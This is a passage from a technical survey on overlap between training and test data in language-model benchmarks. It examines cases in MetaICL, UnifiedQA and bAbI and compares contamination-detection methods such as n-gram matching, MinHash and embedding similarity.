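SICK is a set of sentence pairs for inference. Min and colleagues use it as an unseen task in their large-to-small setting, so it has fewer than 10,000 training examples. They trained on up to 16,384 examples per task, so a model trained according to the printed list could have been trained on all of SICK's training examples, including the 16 in its prompt at test time. The test items could still be new, but SICK would be a seen task.

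WinoGrande is a set of about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options each. The question-answering setting trains on UnifiedQA's version and tests on CrossFit's. A program that compares citations would miss the overlap because the bibliography lists the WinoGrande paper twice, as 2020a and 2020b, and the two versions cite different entries.

The training version probably contains no test items. The smallest version of WinoGrande has 160 training, 1,267 validation and 1,767 test items, according to the dataset catalog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Khashabi and colleagues count about 40,300 training items in the version they used. Adding the validation and test items gives about 43,300, nearly all of WinoGrande. The versions therefore seem to differ only in how much of the training set they include. If so, MetaICL was tested on new examples of a task it had seen in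 training.

UnifiedQA's leave-one-out runs give an idea of how much a second name can hide:

| Removed dataset | Close relative still in training | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | 93.4 | 92.6 |
| ARC, easy part | ARC, hard part | 85.7 | 84.0 |
| ARC, hard part | ARC, easy part | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| OpenBookQA | None | 86.0 | 77.8 |
| NarrativeQA | None | 65.2 | 52.5 |

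Khashabi and colleagues suggest that leaving SQuAD 1.1 out of training made little difference because SQuAD 2.0 mostly covers it. Someone who knew only the datasets' names could report 92.6 as a remarkable score on an unseen dataset. A small drop doesn't prove overlap, though, since the score on MCTest didn't drop when it was left out, and no other version of it was in training.

Two versions of a dataset can also make overlap hard to see in a results table. Khashabi and colleagues fine-tuned UnifiedQA on individual datasets and put an asterisk beside those the model had already been trained on. The plain versions of OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC have the asterisk, but the versions that add retrieved sentences to each question do not, although the questions are the same.

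Starting from UnifiedQA instead of plain T5 raised the score by an average of 4.6 points on those three versions without an asterisk and 0.8 points on the eight tests that used genuinely new datasets. Anyone who relied on the asterisks would combine the two groups and get an average gain of 1.8 points, more than twice the gain on new datasets. Most of the difference comes from the hard part of ARC, which gained 8.8 points.

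A dataset can also appear several times among the unseen tasks. MetaICL's 22 question-answering targets include three versions of OpenBookQA and at least two each of the science question datasets QASC and QuaRTz. These repeats give a few datasets extra weight, though they leak no answers. If a model gains 11 points on every version of OpenBookQA and nothing elsewhere, its average gain is 1.5 points, instead of about half a point if OpenBookQA counted once. Iyer and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the versions of each task first.

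### The same texts with different labels

ETHOS is a set of online comments, each with several labels, such as whether it attacks people for their gender, race or religion. CrossFit makes each label a separate task. MetaICL's classification setting trains the model on the labels for gender, disability, sexual orientation and whether the comment attacks an individual or a group, then tests it on the labels for race, religion and national origin.

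Holding out test examples separately for each task doesn't prevent this overlap. For datasets without a development set, Ye and colleagues set aside 20% of the examples for testing. If they draw this 20% independently for each of the seven labels, a comment in the race task's test set has an 80% chance of being in any other given label's training set, and a 99.8% chance of being in at least one of the four training tasks. If they draw the same 20% every time, the chance is zero, so a builder can prevent the overlap by splitting the comments once, before turning the labels into tasks.

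The training labels can make the test answers easier to guess, even though they don't include them. Suppose a comment attacks a religious group, and the model has learned that the answers for gender, disability and sexual orientation are all "no" for that comment. If every comment in the set attacks some group, a "yes" for religion, race or national origin becomes more likely.

A Yelp review's star rating nearly determines its sentiment label, so a model that has memorized a review's one-star rating can infer that the review is negative. Both Yelp tasks have the same citation, a 2015 paper, but this doesn't establish that they share reviews. Even if all the reviews differ, both tasks require judging sentiment, so the setting does not separate abilities as Min and colleagues intended. The overlap was easy to miss because CrossFit's categories treat a star rating as a number rather than a class.

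The stance tasks overlap less than the ETHOS tasks, although the two groups look similar in the task lists. In the stance tasks, the model judges whether a tweet is for or against something. It trains on tweets about Hillary Clinton, abortion and climate change, and is tested on tweets about feminism and atheism. Remembering a tweet about abortion does not give it the answer for a different tweet. In FLEX's terms, this is domain transfer, because the labels are familiar but the subject is new.

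### Datasets made from other datasets

WSC and WNLI both come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a small set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In one well-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big. The WSC task is to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy, and the WNLI task is to decide whether the sentence implies that the trophy is too big. The answer to both is yes, and either answer can be inferred from the other.

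MetaICL's NLI setting trains on WSC and tests on WNLI. The two datasets' shared citation shows that both come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, but not how many sentences WSC's training set shares with WNLI's test set. Since the challenge is small, a builder should compare the datasets sentence by sentence before putting them on opposite sides of a split.

SciTail needs a similar check. Its paper's title describes it as an inference dataset made from science question answering. When MetaICL trains on other formats and tests on question answering, SciTail is one of the training tasks, and the unseen test tasks include SciQ, ARC and other science questions. If a SciTail statement combines one of those questions with its correct answer, the label "follows" reveals that answer during training. Dataset names and citations aren't enough to determine whether this happens.

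### Altered versions of BoolQ in UnifiedQA

Two of UnifiedQA's twelve unseen datasets are altered versions of BoolQ, which UnifiedQA was trained on. NP-BoolQ contains natural-sounding variations of BoolQ questions. BoolQ-CS is a contrast set, in which experts changed BoolQ items to depart from the dataset's usual patterns.

Such changes can make a memorized answer useless or harmful. One BoolQ question is whether America was the first country to have a president, and the answer is "no". The altered question might be whether any country had a president before America, and the answer is then "yes". A model that recognizes the passage and repeats the old answer gets this wrong. Memorizing the original helps if the alteration leaves the answer unchanged. Neither effect occurs if the original came from BoolQ's evaluation set, because the model was not trained on it.

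The scores look more like reading ability than remembered answers:

| UnifiedQA model | BoolQ | NP-BoolQ | BoolQ-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77.1 | 59.4 | 58.1 |
| Base | 82.5 | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Large | 86.1 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | 89.3 | 78.4 | 77.0 |
| 11 billion parameters | 90.2 | 81.3 | 80.4 |

The gap between scores on BoolQ and on the altered sets shrinks from 18 or 19 points to 9 or 10 as models get larger. Larger models usually memorize more, so if they were repeating BoolQ's answers, the gap would probably widen wherever the alteration had reversed the answer.

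The remaining gap is not evidence of memorization either, because a loss of 10 points on a contrast set's altered items is not unusual, even for a dataset the model has never trained on. UnifiedQA was not trained on the reading datasets Quoref, ROPES and DROP. Its largest model scored 8.2 points lower on Quoref's contrast set than on Quoref and 21.5 points lower on the one for ROPES, but 7.6 points higher on the one for DROP.

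The two altered BoolQ sets are unseen only in a weak sense. A model trained on BoolQ alone scored 79.1 and 78.6 on them, so the other seven training datasets added only about 2 points. On MultiRC, the one unseen yes/no set not made from BoolQ, the full model scored only 59.9. The good scores on the altered sets support the claim that UnifiedQA handles modified BoolQ questions, which is much narrower than the claim that it handles new yes/no datasets.

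Without NP-BoolQ and BoolQ-CS, UnifiedQA's 15-point average lead over the best single-format model falls to 7 points.

The twelve datasets also come from only eight sources, seven of which were absent from training. Quoref, ROPES and DROP each appear twice, once in the original version and once as a contrast set, and two more sets come from BoolQ. This count covers only known relationships between datasets, and other researchers have since compared UnifiedQA's training and test data item by item.

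### Different questions about the same passages

If a benchmark used SQuAD 1.1 for training and only the unanswerable questions added in SQuAD 2.0 for testing, the training and test sets could share passages but no questions or answers. MetaICL's lists contain no confirmed case of this kind of overlap across a split.

Sharing a broad source such as Wikipedia seems to matter little. BoolQ and SQuAD both use Wikipedia paragraphs, but Khashabi and colleagues found that they barely help each other. In their pilot, adding BoolQ to the training data changed the SQuAD 1.1 score from 85.9 to 85.8. The pilot did not test the effect of having the same paragraphs in both the training and test data, which could be larger.

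The effect of shared text also depends on what the model learns to predict. Channel MetaICL predicts the input from the answer, so unlike ordinary MetaICL, it is trained to predict the wording of every comment and review. Memorizing a text makes it more probable under every label, so most of the effect should cancel when the model compares labels. It may not cancel if the model memorizes the text together with a related label, as could happen with Yelp.

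Training on inputs has also spread to instruction tuning. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) trained models to predict the instructions as well as the answers. On all seven training datasets, these models copied the training answers less closely than models trained on answers alone. The largest drop in BLEU, which measures matching word sequences, was from 61.0 to 53.9. The comparison did not cover how well the models remembered the inputs, which is what matters for shared passages.

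### Duplicates inside one dataset

Even a single dataset can have the same items in its training and test sets. Shi checked two of the 20 artificial reasoning tasks in bAbI, each with 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples. In task 17, which asks about the relative positions of objects, 23.2% of the test examples also appear in the training set. In task 19, which asks for a route between two places, 80.2% do. The comparison covers only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, so the full stories may differ.

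Shi concluded that high scores on these tasks do not truly reflect reasoning ability, but the duplicates alone do not show this. Shi's own model scored 99.98% on task 19. Even if all its errors were on the 19.8% of examples without a duplicate, it got at least 99.9% of those right. Another model, the Recurrent Relational Network, scored 49.8% on the same task, so it failed on many examples whose essential content was in its training data.

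Other faults that Shi found in bAbI explain the high scores better. The stories use the same four names and only four spatial relations, and each question can be answered from just one or two sentences of the story. A model can learn these patterns and do well on new items without learning to reason about space more generally.

Shi's replacement, StepGame, describes the positions of objects in chains of one to ten steps, with 26 possible names and eight relations. Longer chains allow so many combinations that random repeats are very unlikely. Shi reports an overlap of 1.09% between the training and test sets, all of it in the one-step examples.

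This figure seems too low. Shi's formula allows only 10,400 different one-step examples. If the 10,000 one-step training examples were drawn at random from these, about 62% of the one-step test examples would be repeats. If the test set had equal numbers of examples for each of the ten lengths, these repeats would make up about 6% of it. Either the program that generated the data avoided repeats, or the count used a stricter definition of a match. Neither possibility affects the longer examples.

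Five earlier models averaged between 74% and 99% on the two bAbI tasks, but 16% to 41% on StepGame chains of up to five steps. That drop can't measure the effect of duplicates, because StepGame also has more names and relations, longer chains, and distracting sentences.

Duplicates like bAbI's do little harm when the whole dataset is unseen and the model gets only a few examples. If each of the 232 repeated test examples in task 17 has one copy in the training set, a random prompt of 16 training examples will contain, on average, 0.4 of those copies. But if another version of the dataset is among the seen tasks, the model can train on all 232 copies. A dataset that appears under two names may therefore leak test answers even when the builder keeps to its official training and test split.

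### How far overlap could explain MetaICL's gains

Min and colleagues published averages for each setting but no scores for individual tasks, so the effect of the overlaps can't be calculated directly, though the averages do set limits on it. The table compares the better MetaICL variant in each setting with the untrained model that gets the same examples. The last column shows how many points overlap would have to add to each affected task to account for MetaICL's whole lead.

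| Setting | Lead | Affected unseen tasks | Points needed per affected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks to NLI | 14.7 | 2 of 8 | 59 |
| Question answering to question answering | 5.2 | 1 of 22 | 114 |
| Classification to classification | 4.4 | 5 of 20 | 18 |
| Other formats to classification | 4.3 | 1 of 20 | 86 |

Overlap in WinoGrande can't explain the lead in question answering, because it would have to raise a score by 114 points on a scale of 100. It is also very unlikely that overlap added 86 points on Yelp, or 59 points each on SICK and WNLI. But it could still account for a substantial part of the lead in the NLI setting. If it added 20 points on each of the two tasks, the average would be 5 points too high.

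In the classification setting, 18 points per task is a more plausible effect, so overlap could in principle explain the entire lead. However, the "other formats to classification" setting has the same 20 unseen tasks but no ETHOS labels or stance topics in training, and Channel MetaICL did equally well in both settings. The related tasks apparently gave it little advantage, although the two training sets differ in many other ways and opposite effects could have canceled out. Ordinary MetaICL did about 5 points better after training on classification, and overlap may have contributed to that.

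### Shared items and shared skills

One way to sort these cases is to imagine a program that stores every training example and learns nothing else. It can look up a text and repeat or combine the stored answers, but it can't produce an answer for a text it hasn't stored.

The two sides of a split share items wherever this program would beat guessing. It would do so on WNLI if the training data contained the same Winograd sentences, on Yelp if it contained the same reviews, and perhaps on ETHOS by elimination. High scores on such items are not evidence of any ability to learn. The remedy is to remove the shared items or the training task and recalculate the score. The result for the remaining items can still be sound.

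The program would gain nothing on the stance topics, since all the tweets are new. A model that does well on them has used a skill. Its score is valid, but it supports only the claim that the model can apply a familiar kind of judgment to a new subject. The same is true of altered BoolQ questions, as long as the alterations make the old answers unreliable.

SICK and WinoGrande show that keeping test items out of the training data is not always enough. If their official training and test sets are properly separated, the scores are valid measures of performance on new examples. But neither dataset is an unseen task for a model that has trained on it, so the claim about unseen tasks is false for these two, and the average supporting it should exclude them.

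Training and test tasks share skills much more often than they share items, and this affects how to interpret experiments on which training tasks help. Min and colleagues trained Channel MetaICL on 50 random sets of seven tasks and looked for tasks associated with a high average score. The five most helpful included a task on offensive tweets and the natural language inference (NLI) dataset MNLI. Five of the 26 unseen tasks are about hate speech and four are NLI tasks, so both of these training tasks closely resembled some of the unseen ones.

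That can't be the whole explanation, because RACE's middle school exams were among the least helpful tasks even though ten of the targets are multiple-choice questions. The estimates are also very noisy, since each training task appeared in only about six of the 50 sets.

In another experiment, Min and colleagues compared training on 13 varied tasks with training on 13 tasks limited to sentiment, topics and hate speech. MetaICL scored 45.6 with the varied set and 38.8 with the limited one. Channel MetaICL scored 47.2 and 45.3, respectively. They concluded that the diversity of training tasks is an important reason for the method's success.

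But the varied set also included inference, paraphrase and question-answering tasks, while the limited set had none. Those three families account for 16 of the 26 unseen tasks. The advantage may therefore come from training on tasks similar to the test tasks, with diversity itself contributing little. A fairer experiment would compare a varied and a limited training set that are each related to the same number of unseen tasks.

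## Searching for overlap between training and test tasks

Task lists can show that two datasets are related, but not how many items they share. To find that out, someone has to compare the texts. A person who has both datasets can start with the cheapest check and then move on to slower ones:

| Step | Catches | Misses | Wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare names, sources and dates | Renamed copies, datasets made from one another | Undocumented borrowing | Datasets that share only a broad source |
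| Exact matching | Verbatim copies | Copies with even one changed word | Short questions about different passages |
| N-gram matching | Partial and slightly altered copies | Paraphrases, translations, very short items | Shared instructions, passages and quotations |
| Embedding similarity | Many paraphrases | Some paraphrases | Different questions on the same subject |
| Reading the flagged pairs | Most of the wrong flags | Anything the earlier steps didn't flag | A few pairs on which readers disagree |

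### Names, sources and dates

Comparing names and citations takes almost no effort, and it was enough to find SICK and WinoGrande on both the training and test sides of MetaICL's splits. Dates can also rule out overlap. Chanda and colleagues point out that the T0 data dates from October 2021, while the science benchmark GPQA came out in November 2023 with newly written questions. The T0 data therefore can't contain those questions. This argument doesn't work for a new benchmark that reuses old questions, such as MMLU-Pro, which appeared in 2024 but draws partly on the older MMLU.

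### Exact matching

Exact matching compares texts character by character after normalisation, which removes differences that don't matter. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) converted answers to lower case and removed punctuation, articles and extra spaces, so that "The Pancreas." matches "pancreas". Other languages need other rules. For Arabic, *Jais 3* (2026) also merged variant forms of the same letter and removed vowel marks.

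The best way to find overlap is to compare the original fields of each item, before they are put into templates. If a WSC item and a WNLI item are built on the same sentence, comparing the whole items won't produce a match, but comparing the sentences will.

Matching a single field can also produce false matches. The MCTest question "Who was Billy?" would match the same question about a different story with a different Billy. For reading comprehension, the passage has to match as well.

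Exact matching alone can greatly underestimate overlap. Lewis and colleagues found that about 30% of the test questions in three question-answering datasets had a reworded duplicate in the training set, although none had an exact duplicate there. *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026) reports a similar gap for a benchmark of short programs. Of the benchmark's 400 test items, 8.5% are exact copies of a training item, but 74.5% are variants of one.

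### N-gram matching

An n-gram search looks for shared runs of n words or tokens. The simplest rule flags a test item if it shares any n-gram with the training data. *Tmax* (2026), a report on training AI agents to use a computer's command line, describes such a search using 13-token runs, the same length that Iyer and colleagues used for OPT-IML Bench.

A stricter rule looks at how much of the test item matches. The Allen Institute for AI used one for its Tülu 3 models, as described in *Tulu 3* (2024). For each pair of a test item and a training item, the developers calculated

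coverage = (test tokens inside at least one shared 8-gram) / (all test tokens).

They flagged the test item if its coverage by any single training item exceeded 50%.

The choice of n matters most for altered copies. Suppose someone copies a 20-word question but changes the tenth word, leaving unchanged runs of 9 and 10 words. With n = 8, both runs match and coverage is 95% (19 of 20 words), but with n = 13, nothing matches. A 12-word question can't match at n = 13 even if the copy is perfect, so short items need a separate exact search.

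A smaller n also produces more accidental matches. If any shared n-gram is enough to flag an item, lowering n never removes a flag, since two texts that share a 13-gram also share at least six 8-grams.

The value of n is hard to interpret without its unit. *Jais 3* compares two tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The first uses 4.17 tokens per Arabic word and the second 1.86, so a run of 8 tokens covers about two words with the first and more than four with the second. Some searches count characters instead. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which introduces a tool for searching very large text collections, looks for runs of 50 characters.

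To save time, some programs check an n-gram only every few tokens, a distance called the stride. A shared run of L tokens contains L − n + 1 n-grams, so the search is certain to hit one of them only if the stride is at most L − n + 1. With n = 8, the Jais developers could use a stride of at most 3 and still be sure of finding a complete copy of even their shortest test entry. The software's default stride of 10 could have missed 7.61% of the entries.

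MinHash is a faster way to find texts that are similar overall. The Jais developers used it to remove duplicates from their training data, and *FlexiSLM* (2026) reports using it to compare training and evaluation prompts for a speech model. In the Jais version, it works like this:

1. Cut each text into overlapping pieces of 13 characters.
2. Put all possible pieces in a random order and record which of the text's pieces comes first. Do this for 128 random orders.
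3. Group the records into 9 bands of 13, leaving a few unused, and treat two texts as possible duplicates if they agree on every record in at least one band.

The chance that two texts agree on one record equals s, the number of pieces in both texts divided by the number in at least one of them. The chance that they agree on every record in at least one of the nine 13-record bands is therefore 1 − (1 − s¹³)⁹. This is 99.8% for s = 0.95, 69% for s = 0.85 and 8% for s = 0.70, so the method detects close copies reliably but few looser resemblances.

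### Two exam questions with the same content

Suppose a training set contains the question "Which organ releases insulin when blood sugar rises after a meal?" and the test set contains "After a meal, blood sugar rises. Where in the body does the insulin come from?" The answer to both is "the pancreas".

The training question has 11 words and so four 8-grams, the first being "which organ releases insulin when blood sugar rises". The test question has 15 words and eight 8-grams. The questions share no 8-grams, because their longest shared runs, "after a meal" and "blood sugar rises", are three words each.

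The pair stays below Tülu 3's 50% threshold however low n is set. With n = 3, the shared runs cover 6 of the 15 test words, or 40%. Even with n = 1, coverage is only 7/15, or 47%, because "insulin" is the only other shared word. A rule that flags any shared 3-gram would catch the pair, but it would also flag every other text that contains "after a meal".

Searching by answer does find the pair. Both answers normalise to "pancreas", so a program can list every training question with that answer for a person to read.

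### Questions, answers or both

Lewis and colleagues searched in this way. They took 1,000 test questions from each dataset and showed annotators up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer. If there were more than 50, the annotators saw those that shared the most words with the test question. They then marked whether any of these was a paraphrase of the test question with the same answer. The results for answers and questions were very different:

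| Dataset | Test questions with a duplicate in training | Test answers also in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

Looking for shared answers is a good way to find possible duplicates, but a shared answer is poor evidence that two questions are duplicates, because many unrelated questions can have the same answer, such as "David Bowie".

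In a sample of 100 duplicates, 81 differed by only one or two words. Identifying another 14 required some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and the remaining 5 required more understanding or knowledge. An n-gram search with a small n would probably have found many of the 81, but a 13-gram search could have missed them because questions this short often contain fewer than 13 words.

Searching by answer is useless when many items have the same answer. A search for "yes" in BoolQ would return a large part of the dataset. Matching the inputs works better for such tasks. *Tülu 3* also matched only prompts, but did so because people who build training sets often have a language model rewrite the answers. For multiple-choice questions, *Olmo 3* matched the full text of the answer instead of its letter.

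A match on the question alone does not prove that the test answer leaked, since the training item may have a different answer or none. An audit should therefore report separately how many test items match on the question and how many match on both question and answer.

### Matches caused by a template or a passage

Suppose a collection starts every item with the same 15-word instruction: "Read the following question carefully and choose the one correct answer from the options below." A training item continues with "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and a test item with "Who wrote Hamlet?" The questions are unrelated, but the items share three 13-grams. The instruction makes up 15 of the test item's 18 words, so coverage is 83%, well above Tülu 3's threshold.

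Searching the fields before adding templates avoids this. Iyer and colleagues searched after filling in the templates, which may be one reason so many pairs of tasks needed a human decision.

Shared passages cause the same error. One of the Jais training sets consists of records of a model answering questions using Wikipedia passages. A MinHash comparison of the full records would have removed 2,177 of them, 99.95% of those wrongly, because the passages were much longer than the questions. When the developers left out the passages, the comparison flagged two records, one of them wrongly.

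The share of wrong flags can also vary greatly between training sets. When the Jais developers compared their main training data with their benchmarks, 111,089 lines matched. They removed 15,689 (14%), because the rest matched only Quranic verses, sayings of the Prophet or standard instructions. One such text appeared in 11,485 documents. In a smaller training set for a later stage, they removed all but 3 of the 1,955 flagged lines.

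Other builders filter out common text automatically. *MixtureVitae* (2025) removes very common words and standard exam instructions before the search, and ignores any 13-gram that appears in a benchmark's own training split. This removes templates, but it can also hide real duplicates. In bAbI, for example, many test questions also appear in the training split, so the search would ignore much of the text it is meant to find.

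*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a more selective rule for writing tasks. The search counted two prompts as a match only if they were identical or shared both an n-gram and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a name. It removed 27 of 12,999 training prompts.

### Embedding similarity

Comparing embeddings can match a test question about insulin to a similar training question even if the two share few words. A model called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test item, a program then finds the training items with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

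Nearest-neighbor search can match questions that have different answers. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, give an example from Natural Questions. The test question is who heads the executive department of West Virginia's government, and its nearest training question is who heads the executive branch of "the government". The answers are presumably the governor and the president.

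Embedding searches also miss duplicates. Lewis and colleagues built a system that copied the answer of the most similar training question. On test questions with a known duplicate, it was right 69% to 82% of the time when it compared embeddings and 57% to 69% when it compared words, depending on the dataset. Most of its errors came from retrieving a question that was not the duplicate. Someone who reads only the nearest training item would therefore probably miss about two or three in ten duplicates, so it is worth reading several.

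Kambhatla and colleagues used the same copying method to measure overlap in eleven datasets. These are their results for four of them, in percent correct:

| Dataset | Random guessing | Copying the nearest label | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 25.7 | 89.8 | 95.5 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 48.9 | 78.9 | 96.8 |
| MNLI (inference) | 33.2 | 45.9 | 89.9 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | 49.6 | 51.8 | 78.4 |

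They interpreted high scores as a sign of overlap between training and test sets, but a high score doesn't require any shared items. Two different articles about insurance companies will usually both have the label "business", so copying labels from similar articles works on AG News even if every test article is new. The method mostly shows how well a system can score using similarity alone. It also requires both datasets to have the same labels, which is rare when the training and test tasks differ.

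A general-purpose encoder is better for an overlap search than one trained on the task being searched. With an encoder that Kambhatla and colleagues had trained on MNLI itself, copying labels scored 89.1 instead of 45.9, but the average word overlap between a test item and its nearest training item fell from 34% to 12%. This encoder had learned to group items by label, which made it less useful for finding copied content.

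### Thresholds for single items

There is no standard threshold for deciding when two items match. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) notes that methods differ so much that published overlap figures are hard to compare. *Infini-gram mini* uses two cutoffs to sort test items into three groups. An item is clean if less than 20% of its 50-character runs appear in the training text, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between.

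Embedding thresholds are harder to choose, because different encoders give different values for the same pair. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) treats similarities from 0.75 to 0.95 as possible paraphrases and leaves higher values to exact matching. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), which studies training problems with checkable answers, reports that 88% of sampled removals were wrong at a threshold of 0.80, compared with 20% at 0.95 and 25% at 0.98. The 0.80 threshold also removed more than twelve times as many items as a policy of judging each pair.

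The main cause was problem templates that recurred with the same scenario but different numbers. The Tülu 3 developers made the opposite judgment about such mathematics problems, counting them as contamination and considering it an advantage of n-gram matching that it found them. Which judgment is right depends on what the score is used to claim. A memorised answer is useless once the numbers change, so the score can still show that the model solves new problems of a type it has seen, but not that it solves types it hasn't seen.

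A builder can also test a threshold on pairs with a known relationship. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) did this for images by cropping, rotating or recolouring 5,000 pictures and checking whether a search still matched them to the originals. At a threshold of 0.95, the search found every unaltered picture but only 16% of the altered ones. For text, a builder could paraphrase a few hundred test items, add the paraphrases to the training data and count how many the search finds.

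The test should also measure false matches, because the search compares so many pairs. At the same threshold, at most about 2 in 10 million unrelated image pairs matched. Comparing 10,000 test items with six million training examples involves 60 billion pairs, so that rate would produce about 12,000 false matches.

N-gram and embedding searches can also rank benchmarks differently by overlap. *Optimsyn* (2026) compares a 5-gram search with an embedding search on medical and science questions. With 5-grams, the overlap score was higher for Super GPQA (0.004) than for HealthBench (0.001), but with embeddings it was higher for HealthBench (0.002) than for Super GPQA (0.001).

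### Thresholds for whole datasets

The Tülu 3 developers also considered a whole training set contaminated if it matched more than 2% of the items in any one evaluation. Chanda and colleagues describe the limit as 2% of the whole evaluation suite, which would be much more lenient. A training set could contain every item of an 80-item test and still match only 0.4% of a 20,000-item suite.

The developers dropped every training set that exceeded the limit for overlap with their unseen evaluations. If the overlap was with an evaluation they used during development, they dropped the set only when this did not significantly hurt the model. Otherwise, they removed just the matching items. They removed 11.3% of the mathematics set NuminaMath-TIR, because of overlap with the MATH benchmark, and 0.7% of the safety set WildJailbreak.

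These percentages are shares of the training sets, while the 2% limit is a share of an evaluation, and the two can differ widely. If a training set of 10,000 items contains 50 of the 500 items in a test, removing them shrinks the training set by 0.5%, but 10% of the test had leaked. As with OPT-IML's 1% threshold, small overlaps can also add up unnoticed across many training sets.

### Reading the flagged pairs

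The reviewer of a flagged pair has to decide whether knowing the training answer would give away the test answer. Reviewers should see the complete items, including any passage, and follow written rules for cases such as changed numbers. Two reviewers should judge some of the pairs. When Lewis and colleagues had two people judge the same 100 test questions, the two agreed on 93.

A flagged item can have many possible matches, and all of them need checking. In *What Should We Remove?*, reviewers judged every candidate match for a sampled item before deciding whether its removal was a mistake. If they had judged only one match per item, they could have called a removal wrong even though another training item was a real copy.

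### An audit of 309 training tasks

Chanda and colleagues checked 6,072,160 examples from their 309 source tasks against six benchmarks. They found no exact duplicates after normalisation. They also counted the test items that shared a 13-gram with the training data:

| Benchmark | Test items | Items with a shared 13-gram | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 30 | 0.52% |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 1 | 0.08% |
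| IFEval (instruction following) | 541 | 5 | 0.92% |
| MATH, hardest level | 1,324 | 275 | 20.77% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 112 | 0.93% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 1 | 0.13% |

The 275 matches in MATH may not all be leaks, since mathematics problems often share standard phrases and expressions. Chanda and colleagues say these cases need further review but don't report which ones are leaks, so the true overlap could be anything from almost none to about a fifth of the test. At a minute each, a person could read all 424 flagged items in the table in about seven hours.

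Some of the training data came from the cleaned version of Tülu 3's datasets, but the cleaning doesn't rule out such matches. If a 60-token problem shares a single 13-gram with a training item, the match covers 22% of the problem's tokens. Tülu 3's rule would not flag this overlap, but the audit counts it.

Chanda and colleagues list a search for paraphrases as the third step of their audit but give no results for it. They also seem to have checked only part of the data they describe, since they checked 6.07 million examples but put the size of FLAN 2021 alone at about 17.5 million.

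### Chatbot conversations and two popular tests

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, trained models on new responses to 250,333 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They then compared the collection's prompts with those of three tests, using a similarity threshold of 0.8 for n-grams (of 13 characters) and embeddings:

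| Test | Prompts | Exact | Embedding | N-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 32.50% | 46.25% | 51.25% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 23.73% | 32.05% | 39.01% |
| WildBench | 1,024 | 0.20% | 0.68% | 2.05% |

The paper describes these figures as shares of the training prompts in one place and as shares of the test prompts in another. The arithmetic supports the second description, since 26 of MT-Bench's 80 prompts is exactly 32.5% and 191 of AlpacaEval's 805 is 23.73%. If the figures were shares of the training data, more than 81,000 training prompts would have to match MT-Bench's 80 prompts exactly.

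Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, also found questions from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval in many public training sets. They used an embedding search to find and remove matches but did not report the threshold or the number of items removed, so readers cannot judge how thorough the search was.

Ichinose and colleagues removed training prompts with an n-gram similarity of at least 0.8 to any test prompt and retrained. The win rate of their best model on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares its responses with GPT-4's, fell from 72.9% to 69.6%. The best result with a competing dataset was 35.9%, so most of the lead remained.

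The new training set had only 80,000 examples, and its smaller size probably explains part of the 3.3-point drop. It probably also explains part of the fall in the WildBench score, from 54.1 to 52.1, since at most about 2% of WildBench prompts had overlapped. Ichinose and colleagues did not report a filtered result for MT-Bench, the test with the most overlap.

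## When the base model has already read the test data

Even when the training and test tasks in a collection don't overlap, the test tasks may not be new to the model. Its pre-training data may have included them before anyone built the collection.

Ye and colleagues guarded against this in part by choosing T5-v1.1 over the original T5. The original's pre-training included labelled datasets, possibly for some of the tasks that CrossFit treats as unseen, while T5-v1.1's pre-training used only C4, a large filtered collection of web pages.

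This excluded the datasets that the developers had added on purpose, but not those already on the web pages. C4 could still contain a film review from a sentiment dataset, along with its rating.

### Four things a base model may have read

Take BioTrueFalse, the invented set of true-or-false biology statements from the first section, and suppose a researcher uses it as an unseen task. One test item is "The pancreas produces insulin." The pre-training text could contain four kinds of relevant material:

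| Material | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs alone | The test statements, with no sign of which are true | Usually small, because the answers are missing |
| Test inputs with answers | The same statements, each marked true or false | The model can repeat memorized answers |
| Semantic duplicates | "Which organ makes insulin? The pancreas." | The model can work out the answer, and a text search probably misses the match |
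| Training examples of the same task | Other biology statements marked true or false | No test answer leaks, but the task isn't new |

Semantic duplicates are hard to define for factual questions, because any text that states the fact answers the question. The idea is more useful for programming and reasoning problems, where the model has to produce a solution.

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) use that term for the presence of a task's training examples in the pretraining data. It undermines few-shot results, though not ordinary supervised tests, in which the model trains on thousands of such examples anyway. If a model has already read 10,000 labelled examples of a task, its score after 16 more doesn't show that it can learn the task from 16.

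### Comparing datasets from before and after the cut-off

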